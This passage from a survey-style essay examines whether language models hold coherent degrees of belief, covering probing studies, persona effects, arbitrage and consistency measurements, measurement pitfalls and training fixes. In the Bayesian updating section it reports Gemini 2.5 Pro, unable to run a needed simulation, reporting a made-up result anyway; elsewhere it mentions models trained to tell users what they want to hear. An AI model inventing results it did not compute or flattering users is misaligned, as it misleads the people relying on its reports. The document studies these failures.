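This is the preface paradox with three propositions. If the model instead draws each answer at random with these probabilities, as chat systems often do, its three answers will be inconsistent about 47% of the time even though its credences never change. A model can also give consistent answers when its credences are incoherent. If its credence is 0.9 that it will rain and 0.4 that it will stay dry, it answers "yes" and "no", which is consistent, but its credences add up to 1.3 instead of 1.

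A model's beliefs could also be defined by what a probe detects inside it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, told the open model Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. Its accuracy on basic facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A probe trained on ordinary prompts also reversed, classifying false answers as factual. The researchers suspected that this probe had detected which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained another on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts to find a signal that stayed the same in both. Judged by its answers or the original probe, the model changed its mind about basic science within a few exchanges, but a probe that worked as the second was meant to would show the same beliefs throughout. That consistency would be partly the researchers'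 doing, since they trained the probe to ignore the opposite-day instruction.

Another option is to treat each output as a noisy measurement of one hidden degree of belief, rather than as the belief itself. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests this approach on 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two experimental conditions will produce the higher average result. Each model received 16 prompts per case, three asking how likely something was and 13 asking for a decision. The paper infers the degree of belief from some responses and uses it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and adding a second hidden number did not noticeably help. Weaker models were much less predictable.

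Some prompts described the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, told that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win 2 points or lose 1. An agent that maximises its expected score would act in all three cases when its credence is above one third. Weaker models used different thresholds depending on the description, and often needed more confidence to accept a bet. The strongest model mostly did neither. So a weaker model that puts an event at 60% but refuses a favourable bet on it may still have a single degree of belief, which it converts into stated probabilities and bets on different scales.

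For the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance, which is useful to anyone who can only question the model. However, each case involved only one uncertain proposition, so the test doesn't show that credences in different propositions are consistent with each other. A model could have stable credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather and still predict its own decisions about each very well.

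### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the model. They note that the usual ways of eliciting credences from people depend on rewards, whereas a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. They propose four standards for deciding whether something inside the model is enough like a belief to deserve the name:

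- Accuracy: it is mostly right about subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it is roughly consistent, stays the same when a sentence is rephrased, and covers combinations such as "P and Q" as well as P and Q separately.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

A representation can meet each standard to some degree, and none is sufficient alone. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. A probe can also be accurate because it detects a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being easy to verify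 online.

Researchers can test for use by altering the representation and checking whether the model's behaviour gets worse in the expected way. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that representation as a belief. The test is harder when we don't know what the model is trying to do, because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. On uniformity, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

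Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring coherence. First, theories of rational belief require it, and beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. Second, a good measurement should give the same result when we measure the same thing in slightly different ways. Third, if the extracted credence in "the cup is to the right of the dog" is very different from the one in "the dog is to the left of the cup", it is unclear what the model believes about the cup. But coherence alone is too weak a requirement. Probes trained only for consistency can find something other than belief, such as a representation of what is true in some imaginary world, which could be perfectly coherent.

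Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes can't test these standards finely enough. Someone may accept a claim as a basis for action without believing it. An engineer might plan as if a rope will hold only half its rated load while believing it will hold all of it. What people accept changes with the stakes, whereas their beliefs should change only with the evidence. A probe could find the same signal for acceptance and belief. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch how the model behaves, which would also help reveal beliefs that are fragmented, as people's can be. This seems a fair criticism of relying on probes alone, though Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use already partly addresses it.

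### If belief requires coherence, can beliefs be incoherent?

The coherence standard could make the inquiry circular. We wanted to find out whether a model's beliefs are coherent, but if only coherent states are beliefs, the answer is always yes. If a model contradicted itself about sparrows, we would have to say that it had no beliefs about them. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis do treat coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs at all.

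Having beliefs requires some coherence, but this requirement is a matter of degree and applies to the whole set of beliefs. Lewis once had three inconsistent beliefs about a street, a railway and their directions. It still made sense to call them beliefs because they belonged to a largely coherent picture of Princeton. Similarly, a model that is reliable about most birds can have inconsistent beliefs about sparrows. But if it contradicted itself about everything, we would have no good way to work out what it believed. On this view, we can discover that a model's beliefs are somewhat incoherent, but not that they are completely incoherent.

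Hofweber and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving coherence out of their definition. Their formula gives a credence in P and a separate one in not-P, and the two need not add up to 1. If they don't, the model is less rational, but it still has credences. But the formula also assigns credences to anything that puts probabilities on "yes" and "no", including a device that chooses between them at random. Something beyond the formula is therefore needed to show that these numbers are beliefs.

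Even if we accept that coherence comes in degrees, choosing a probe for its coherence can make a model look more coherent than it is. Suppose a team tries ten probes, keeps the one with the fewest contradictions, and reports that the model's beliefs are highly coherent. The result may reflect how the team chose the probe more than it reflects the model. It would be better to use some constraints to find the representation and different ones to test it. For example, the team could choose the probe using rephrased and negated sentences, then test it on conjunctions.

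Whether beliefs are automatically coherent also depends on what we think representations are. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea distinguishes between goals inferred from behaviour and goals that are real internal states, and the same distinction applies to beliefs. If beliefs are real internal states, incoherent ones are easy to describe, but as a reader commenting on Shea's article points out, we then have to explain how a system of separate representations becomes coherent at all.

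### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

A model with conflicting credences may be failing to meet the standards of rationality, or those standards may not apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues call the first case irrational, as with a person who holds contradictory beliefs, and the second arational, as with a toaster.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text is arational. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you are not. An internal state of a model that only predicts text has to help with prediction, whether or not it is true. Because people contradict one another in writing, a model trained on their text may well end up with a credence above 0.5 in both P and not-P. Hofweber and colleagues say that a model trained only to predict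 text has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate picture of the world, because the accuracy is only a means to better predictions.

Most models people use have had further training, often based on human ratings of their answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the ratings reward truthfulness, the model's internal states acquire the aim of being true and can become beliefs. Joyce's accuracy argument then applies to the model as it does to people. Training on text selected for being true, or connecting the model to a camera, might have the same effect.

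This argument depends on what the training rewards. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true, and that raters are sometimes wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this kind of training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. They also reject inferring what a system represents from its training goal. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many areas because it is useful. A text predictor might do the same. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this and still deny that the predictor's states are beliefs, so the disagreement is partly about what the word "belief" should mean. It hardly matters for measuring coherence, because whether a single probability distribution fits a set of credences does not depend on whether the model ought to have coherent ones.

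What counts as a belief matters for explaining why a model contradicts itself. If a model trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may have failed to be rational, or it may simply have learned its text well. To separate the two explanations, Hofweber and colleagues suggest training new models on text with a controlled amount of incoherence. They report that in their own related experiments, a model's probabilities followed the amount of incoherence in its data. They see this as largely favouring the idea that rational norms are effective in models, but a model that only learned its data would show the same pattern.

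Shea gives a reason for coherence that doesn't depend on truth. An agent with several goals has to weigh them against one another in a fairly stable way, or it will undo with one action what it achieved with another. Someone who wants both food and the respect of friends shouldn't skip the buffet to keep their respect and then gorge a minute later. Shea treats the mechanisms that prevent this as one dimension of being an agent, alongside sophistication in pursuing goals. A system with more complex ways of choosing actions has more opportunities to undermine itself, so it needs these mechanisms more. An agent doesn't have to be perfectly coherent, since humans are agents and are often substantially incoherent. The argument doesn't apply to a system that only answers questions and pursues no goals of its own.

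### One model playing many roles

A language model, like a novelist, can speak for many characters, and its outputs may conflict even if each character is consistent. Suppose a model sometimes answers as an optimistic forecaster, with credences of 0.9 in dry weather and 0.1 in rain, and sometimes as a pessimistic one, with credences of 0.3 and 0.7. Each forecaster is coherent, since its credences add up to 1. But if the optimist answers "Will it stay dry?" and the pessimist answers "Will it rain?", the user gets credences of 0.9 and 0.7, which add up to 1.6. If the wording didn't affect which forecaster answered, and both were equally likely to answer either question, the average credences would be 0.6 and 0.4, which are coherent.

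Philosophers disagree about which of these speakers, if any, has beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to one conversation thread. The term leaves open whether these are real beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, also take this kind of entity seriously, but they consider personas promising alternatives, whether within one instance or at the level of the whole model. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends the view that personas are fictional characters the model generates. If so, contradictions between personas are not a fault in the model, just as a novelist is not inconsistent because two characters disagree.

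Lampinen and colleagues found that a language model's internal representations can change with the role it is playing. They replayed a scripted argument in which two copies of a model disagree about whether they are conscious. Their probe's results for questions about the model's consciousness switched as the model took each side in turn. In another script, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Afterward, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on basic facts fell only from 99.0% to 95.0%. The changes were much weaker after the model had written an openly fictional story. The researchers see this as role play rather than a change in what the model fundamentally knows or believes. If they are right, even the results of a probe unaffected by opposite-day prompts may reflect the role more than the model.

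Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and testing for coherence within that role, since it is unclear whether probabilities should agree across roles. This way, a model isn't counted as incoherent for doing what someone asked, such as writing speeches for both sides of a debate. The working definition then requires one probability distribution per role instead of one for the whole model. As with compartments in human belief, we could explain away every contradiction by inventing a new role for it, so the tester should fix the role in the prompt before seeing the answers. Even then, the wording of a question may draw the model into a different role.

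One reason to test a model across contexts is that most users don't specify a role, and two people who ask the same question in different words expect the same answer. If a model's credence is 0.8 in one conversation and 0.3 in another, someone with access to both can buy half a ticket for 0.15 in the second, sell it for 0.40 in the first and keep 0.25 whatever happens. Testing each conversation separately would not detect this. Friedman and Duede also propose varying the context to distinguish belief from mere acceptance.

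There is also evidence of stability across contexts. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the most capable models remained highly predictable even when the researchers had fitted their statistical model to other subjects and other ways of describing the decision. But separate runs of one model can differ. The researchers had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Responses that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict responses that followed another, though usually less well than responses that followed the same piece.

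Testing across contexts requires a model to give the same distribution in every context where it is asked the same question, so the definition has to specify which contexts those are. Paraphrases and translations should count, but prompts that contain new evidence should not. An instruction to speak for a flat-earther should not count either, because the question then becomes what the flat-earther would say. An instruction to answer as an economist is a less clear case. If it adds no evidence about tomorrow's weather and the model is still supposed to give its own best estimate, there seems to be no good reason for its credence in rain to change. Longer reasoning is harder to classify, because an agent with logical uncertainty may properly change its credence after more thought, but two users who ask the same question can then get conflicting advice.

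## How consistent language models are when measured

Researchers first tested language models for consistency by rephrasing questions. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar et al., 2021) introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns covering 38 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. A consistent model should fill the blank with the same word in "The capital of Peru is ___" and "Peru's capital city is ___". BERT and other models of the time often gave different answers, although they were much more consistent on some relations than on others.

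*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) describes another failure. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is mostly a failure of closure. A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but not her son lacks a consequence of its beliefs, and it contradicts itself only if it denies that he is her son. Models could usually make the inference when the prompt contained the original fact.

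In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked models for the probabilities of simple combinations of two events. They combined these judgments in ways that should cancel out under the laws of probability, and found systematic errors resembling those people make. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts of real events. They built groups of related questions from prediction markets and news articles, and checked the answers against ten rules. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the test that these two probabilities sum to 1 on 58% of the market questions and 52% of the news questions. It failed almost as often to give matching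 probabilities for two paraphrases of the same question.

Progress since then has been uneven. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 followed the negation rule almost perfectly. But rewording a question can still change a model's confidence in its answer. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, took two phrasings of each of 1,500 facts from ParaRel and sampled 16 answers to each phrasing from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model. Confidence, measured as the share of samples that gave the most common answer, differed by 0.163 on average between the two phrasings. This test can miss some inconsistencies, because a model could give a different answer to each phrasing with equal confidence.

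### Betting against fifteen models

The checks on o1-mini covered only a few questions at a time. Andrews and Sarkar instead computed the arbitrage profit, the most a bettor can guarantee per unit staked, against a whole set of answers. They gave each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock, scaled by their standard deviation, and asked for probabilities about the next day's return. Cut points at −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The model gave the probability of each event in a separate session, to four decimal places, and they used a linear program to find the best bets against the 14 answers.

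The study covered 15 models and 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date. The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Because this profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, GPT-OSS-120B's answers could be made coherent, on average, without changing any of them by more than about 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six of them.

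Accuracy varied much less than coherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error, so lower is better. Answering 0.5 to every question would score 0.25. The models' scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the highest arbitrage profit was almost 100 times the lowest. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. The models still ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The narrow range of accuracy may partly reflect the subject, since next-day stock returns are hard to predict.

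The same method works before the outcome is known. Andrews and Sarkar also asked models about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, and found average profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, respectively.

### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B because early tests suggested it was unusually coherent. When they asked about two stocks, adding questions about both together, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the arbitrage profit by 0.0024. Some increase is expected, because having more bets available never reduces the profit a bettor can guarantee.

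They therefore also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were related. Both sets asked about each of the four ranges for one stock, along with four combinations of ranges for two stocks. In the linked set, the four combinations together made up one of the single-stock ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the other set, the combinations belonged to different single-stock ranges, so the answers had one fewer equation to satisfy. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked set. In a similar test with two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.0021.

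The prompt also affected coherence, even with the same 14 events. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent. Telling the model to count those frequencies itself and then adjust them by judgment made the answers much less coherent. Naming the company made them slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline about it had a larger effect.

Irrelevant remarks could increase the arbitrage profit roughly tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar tried adding seven notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and most of them significantly increased incoherence, including one about a phone battery at 70%. The two that increased it most were a note that was optimistic about the stock and one in which the person claimed to know little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

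The remark about a gut feeling shows how this could happen. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event a probability of 0.3 and its negation 0.7, and the remark pulls each answer a quarter of the way towards 0.7. The answers become 0.4 and 0.7, which add up to 1.1. This test may be slightly unfair, though, because the person has a hunch in one session that the event will happen and in another that it won't, so the two prompts contain different, if very weak, evidence. The remark about coffee contains no evidence about the event, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

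### Asking all the questions together

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the answers less coherent than asking about each event separately. So the benefit seems to come from having the relevant propositions in the same prompt, not just from asking several questions at once.

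*From Prompts to Posteriors* found similar results with 30 sets of questions about future events. It tested three rules: paraphrases should get equal probabilities, an event and its negation should add up to 1, and a more demanding event should never be more probable than a less demanding one. When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every model broke almost every rule in more than half of the cases. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas on a certain date, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When the same questions were asked in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one of the 30.

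These results suggest that the models can apply the laws of probability but don't keep the same set of estimates across sessions. They make a new estimate for each question, and the question's wording affects it. Random variation explains little of the inconsistency for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions.

A coherent dialogue is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because a model can be coherent within each dialogue and still contradict itself across them. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. If it always adjusted its second answer to fit the first, a user who asked first about a blockade would get 35% for and 65% against, while a user who asked first about no blockade would get 88% against and 12% for. Both dialogues would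 be coherent, but the two users would get very different estimates of the chance of a blockade.

Asking related questions together doesn't make every system more coherent. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial "typed-decision" model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. Its answers were equally incoherent whether they sent ten related questions in one request or in ten. The reason is unclear because TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, but Jev may answer each question without using its answers to the others.

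### Which constraints fail most

Li and colleagues measured several constraints on the same 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions, which makes the constraints easier to compare. Each item had exactly three possible labels. For a sentence pair, the labels were that the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it was correct, whether it was not correct, and whether one of the other two was correct. They also asked one multiple-choice question, making ten questions per item.

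Jev was compared with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model run with its reasoning mode switched off. The Qwen figures below come from the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word. X, Y and Z are the three labels, and each number is the average size of the violation.

| Constraint | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| "X" and "not X" add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| "X" and "Y or Z" add up to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
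| "X", "Y" and "Z" add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "Y or Z" equals "Y" plus "Z" | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "Not X" equals "Y or Z" | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| "X" gets the same probability in yes/no and multiple-choice form | 0.091 | 0.131 |
| "Y" is no more probable than "not X" or "Y or Z" | 0.013 | 0.033 |

Jev's largest violations involve three separate probabilities, where a small bias in each one adds up. Exactly one of the three labels is correct, so the average probability for a single label should be one third. Jev's average was 0.380, an excess of 0.047, which comes to 0.141 over three labels. The larger violations therefore don't necessarily mean that three-way relations are especially hard for Jev.

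Judging by its next-word probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B answered "no" to both "X" and "not X" in 196 of 480 pairs. When Li and colleagues asked it to write down a probability instead, its average violation of the negation rule fell from 0.293 to 0.122 and the error changed direction, with "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in only 10. Changing how Qwen's probabilities were elicited made a larger difference here than switching from its written probabilities to Jev.

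The smallest violations are of a constraint that only requires one probability not to exceed another. Paleka and colleagues found a similar pattern in o1-mini, which failed on 18% to 27% of questions where one event implied another, but on 57% to 65% of those where the probabilities of "P", "Q", "P and Q" and "P or Q" had to satisfy an equation. However, inequalities are easier to satisfy than equations, even with inaccurate probabilities. If the right probabilities are 0.1 for Y and 0.8 for "not X", a model could give the badly wrong answers 0.4 and 0.5 without breaking the rule. The higher failure rate in *From Prompts to Posteriors* can also be explained by its test, which used chains of six increasingly demanding events. Each chain contains 15 pairs, and the whole chain counted as a failure if any pair was in the wrong order.

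Matta and colleagues tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking on questions that take two steps, such as "Who is married to the director of this film?", and compared the model's confidence before and after it learned who the director was. They argue that confidence should not fall, because knowing the director makes the question easier. They report that it fell on 31% of questions.

But a coherent agent's confidence can fall. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Smith directed the film and certain that Smith is married to Lee. They should be at least 90% sure that the director's spouse is Lee. If we tell them that the director was Jones, about whose marriage they know nothing, they should become much less confident about who the spouse is. Their earlier beliefs were coherent even though they were mistaken about the director. Some of the 31% may therefore be cases where the model learned that it was wrong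 about the first step.

### Probabilities read from inside the model

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* looks for coherence in a model's activations instead of its answers. It covers 12 open models released in 2024 and early 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and uses statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. A probe estimates the probabilities that each statement is true, false or neither. "Neither" covers statements about invented things, such as a made-up city in a made-up country. Another probe does the same for conditional statements of the form "Given x, P".

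The test checks whether the probabilities for P, for x and for "Given x, P" could all come from one distribution. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs passed, but the typical error was small. The median adjustment needed for coherence was 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings.

The near-total failure is less alarming given how narrow a range the test can allow. The conditional counts as "neither" whenever x is false, so its probability of "neither" must be at least the probability that x is false. It can exceed that by at most the probability that P is "neither". If P has a 1% chance of being "neither", the allowed range is one percentage point wide, and two separately trained measurements could easily miss it. The size of the error is more informative than the pass rate, although it depends partly on the probe, since a simpler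 probe produced larger errors.

The study also measures each belief's graded stability, which is the share of non-rejected statements that the model can assume while keeping the belief above its threshold for believing something. The median across models was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. To test whether stability affects behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability and had a simulated user challenge the model three times. The model's support for the less stable belief fluctuated more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The evidence for each combination was often weak, and the confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11.

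### Updating on evidence

*From Prompts to Posteriors* also tested whether models update their probabilities according to Bayes' rule, which determines how much each new piece of evidence should change them. One test was a game of Twenty Questions about an unknown animal. The researchers asked the model how likely each answer would be for each animal and used these judgments to calculate what it should believe after several answers, so the test compares the model only with itself. Without a reasoning mode, all five models tested soon departed from the probabilities their own judgments implied. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

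In the other test, the model had to identify an invented protein from measurements. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the exact statistical relationship between each protein and each measurement, so only one set of updated probabilities was correct. In one example, the correct probability of the leading candidate was 0.967. Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the true protein was, on average, more than 0.3 below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments.

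Reasoning was not enough when the calculation had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that it needed to run a simulation but couldn't run one, and it reported results anyway. It gave one protein a probability of 0.847 when the correct value was about 0.261. Once it could run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and got 0.266. As with the 14 stock questions, the model did well when it had everything relevant in one place and enough means to work through it, and a request for a single number provides neither.

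### What can distort the measurements

An incoherence score depends on which events the researchers choose. Suppose the arbitrage profit is 0.001 for questions about one stock and 0.005 for questions about another, and no question links them. The average is 0.003, but a bettor who can use both sets will bet only on the questions about the second stock and guarantee 0.005. The combined score is therefore higher than the average, even though the answers are the same.

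Comparisons between studies are even riskier. For an event and its negation, the arbitrage profit is half the gap between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities, so Jev's average gap of 0.064 corresponds to a profit of 0.032. That is about 15 times GPT-OSS-120B's 0.0021, but Jev isn't necessarily 15 times less coherent, because one model was classifying texts and the other was forecasting stock returns.

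Rounding can also produce incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding could create an arbitrage profit of at most 0.00005. If they had asked for whole percentages, it could have created as much as 0.005, more than twice the average they found for GPT-OSS-120B. Many models tend to give round numbers even when the instructions allow more precise ones. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote down its probabilities, 70% of its answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. Rounding is a particular concern for *From Prompts to Posteriors*, which counts even the smallest deviation as a violation. Several of its published examples involve differences of only five percentage points between answers that are all multiples of five.

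Random variation between answers makes a model look less coherent than it is. Suppose a model's average answers are 0.6 for an event and 0.4 for its negation, but each answer varies by a few points. The sum will sometimes be above 1 and sometimes below it, so the average absolute error will be above zero even though the average sum is 1. To account for this, Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice. The variation between repetitions could explain a gap of about 0.013, a fifth of the 0.064 they measured. Paleka and colleagues instead ignored violations below a threshold, reasoning that a forecaster who says 48% one time and 50% the next is not badly flawed.

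The ParaRel result for Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking may contain a good deal of this noise. If a model gives its most common answer half the time, two batches of 16 samples will differ by about 0.14 on average, even if the question's wording has no effect. The measured difference was 0.163. Noise should shrink with more samples, but Matta and colleagues found that the average difference across six models rose from 0.438 with four samples to 0.508 with 16. The wording seems to matter a great deal in those models, at least.

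A model can pass some consistency tests by being very confident in every answer. When Matta and colleagues asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking how likely its answers were to be correct, it nearly always gave a probability close to 1. Its stated confidence therefore differed by only 0.025 between paraphrases, and it broke the rule for two-step questions only 4.9% of the time. It also seemed to multiply probabilities correctly, because 1 times 1 is 1. But its confidence was just as high for answers that excluded each other, so the sum of its confidence over the different answers it gave to the same question missed the required total of 1 by 5.06 on average.

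For this reason, Li and colleagues also compared Jev and Qwen3.8-27B only where both gave similar probabilities to a label. In those cases, Jev's average violation of the negation rule was 0.028, compared with 0.257 for Qwen's next-word probabilities, so greater confidence does not explain Jev's advantage. Memory, like overconfidence, can make a model look more coherent. A model that had seen the stock returns in training could answer 0 or 1 to every question and be perfectly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar chose dates after GPT-OSS-120B's release to limit this risk, but some of the other 14 models had training data from after those dates.

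Cautious answers can pass consistency tests just as easily. A forecaster who says 50% to everything satisfies the rules for negations and paraphrases. In the test with three labels, a system that always gave one third to each label and two thirds to its negation would satisfy every constraint while ignoring the text. Li and colleagues therefore also checked which label each system gave the highest probability. That label matched the reference answer for 63.8% of the items with Jev and 56.3% with Qwen3.8-27B.

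## Why consistency is hard to train in, and what has been tried

Developers have had trouble training a model that gives informative answers without contradicting itself. There are too many consistency constraints to list or check. A language model also has no single store of beliefs from which it reads all its answers, and the usual training objectives never compare two answers to the same question. These causes are separate, so a method that addresses one may leave the others in place.

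### Too many constraints and no shared record

Even simple subjects produce a huge number of constraints. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) contains 2,612 general rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) applies a slightly smaller set of these rules to 85 animals and plants, which gives 169,913 specific constraints. Each of these links only two facts, and constraints on larger groups of facts would be far more numerous. Even if the list were complete, checking it would be an NP-complete problem. Trainers can therefore show a model only a small sample of constraints and hope that it generalises.

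De Kleer's truth maintenance system explicitly recorded which conclusions depended on which assumptions. A language model computes each answer afresh from its weights and the prompt, and nothing forces it to use its answer to "Is a swallow a fish?" when it computes the answer to "Does a swallow have gills?" Kassner and colleagues found that Macaw said swallows have gills, but answered correctly when the question came with a reminder that swallows are not fish. Macaw could draw the inference, but only did so when the prompt included the relevant fact. This fits the finding that models contradict themselves much less when related questions are in one prompt.

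Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, blame the training objective. Supervised training raises the probability of a given answer to each question, and reinforcement learning rewards each answer a model produces. Both objectives add up scores for single answers. A model that agrees with whatever each user already believes can therefore give replies that each look reasonable, and the inconsistency shows only when conversations are compared. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency could emerge from such training if the data were regular enough and covered enough cases, but they doubt that more data will be enough, because developers have already used most of the easily available text and the inconsistencies remain.

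### Two writers who disagree

A theorem in Dragonevskiy's 2026 single-author preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, isolates the effect of the training objective. Suppose two writers each contribute 500 training texts. One always asserts a proposition P and writes formally 70% of the time. The other always denies P and writes formally 30% of the time.

| Style | Texts asserting P | Texts denying P | Share asserting P |
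|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 350 | 150 | 0.7 |
| Casual | 150 | 350 | 0.3 |

Language models first learn by predicting text. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If writers affirm P 70% of the time in formal contexts and 30% of the time in casual ones, a perfect predictor gives P a probability of 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Giving P a probability of 0.5 in both would be consistent, but it would raise the average penalty for this answer from 0.611 to 0.693, so training moves the model away from consistency here.

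Anyone who can question the model in both styles can sell it a ticket on P for 0.70 in the formal style and buy one from it for 0.30 in the casual style. The payouts cancel, so the bettor makes a sure profit of 0.40 with one ticket each way. Dragonevskiy states the theorem in this form. If the total stake is capped at 1, as in the definition of arbitrage profit, the bettor can trade only half a ticket each way and makes 0.20. The model is coherent within each style, since its credences in P and not-P add up to 1. More text from the same two writers wouldn't help, because it would only move the model closer to 0.7 and 0.3.

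One could object that the model is reasoning well, since formal style is evidence that the first writer produced the text. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that the situation changes once people use the model to get answers. A user chooses the style or language of a question freely, so this choice is no evidence about P. Training a model only to predict text doesn't teach it this, because nothing in the objective identifies the two styles as ways of asking the same thing. On this view, the defect is a mismatch between imitating text and advising a user, not a mistake in probability.

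The reply seems right, but it doesn't support Dragonevskiy's further claim that only an objective that compares contexts can close the gap. The theorem is about imitation. If trainers scored each answer against the truth, a perfect model would have the same credence in P in both styles, even though the objective never compared them. There is some evidence that this works in practice. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes and found that coherence violations shrank without anyone targeting them. But trainers can score answers this way only when they know the right answer, which excludes many of the questions people ask.

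### Repairing the answers afterwards

A separate program can correct a model's answers without changing the model. BeliefBank stores the answers of a model called Macaw, Macaw's confidence in each answer, and a set of weighted rules. A solver then looks for the truth values with the lowest total penalty. Breaking a rule adds the rule's weight to the penalty, and overturning an answer adds Macaw's confidence in that answer, multiplied by a factor that sets how much the raw answers count. This is much like Thagard and Verbeurgt's search for the best compromise.

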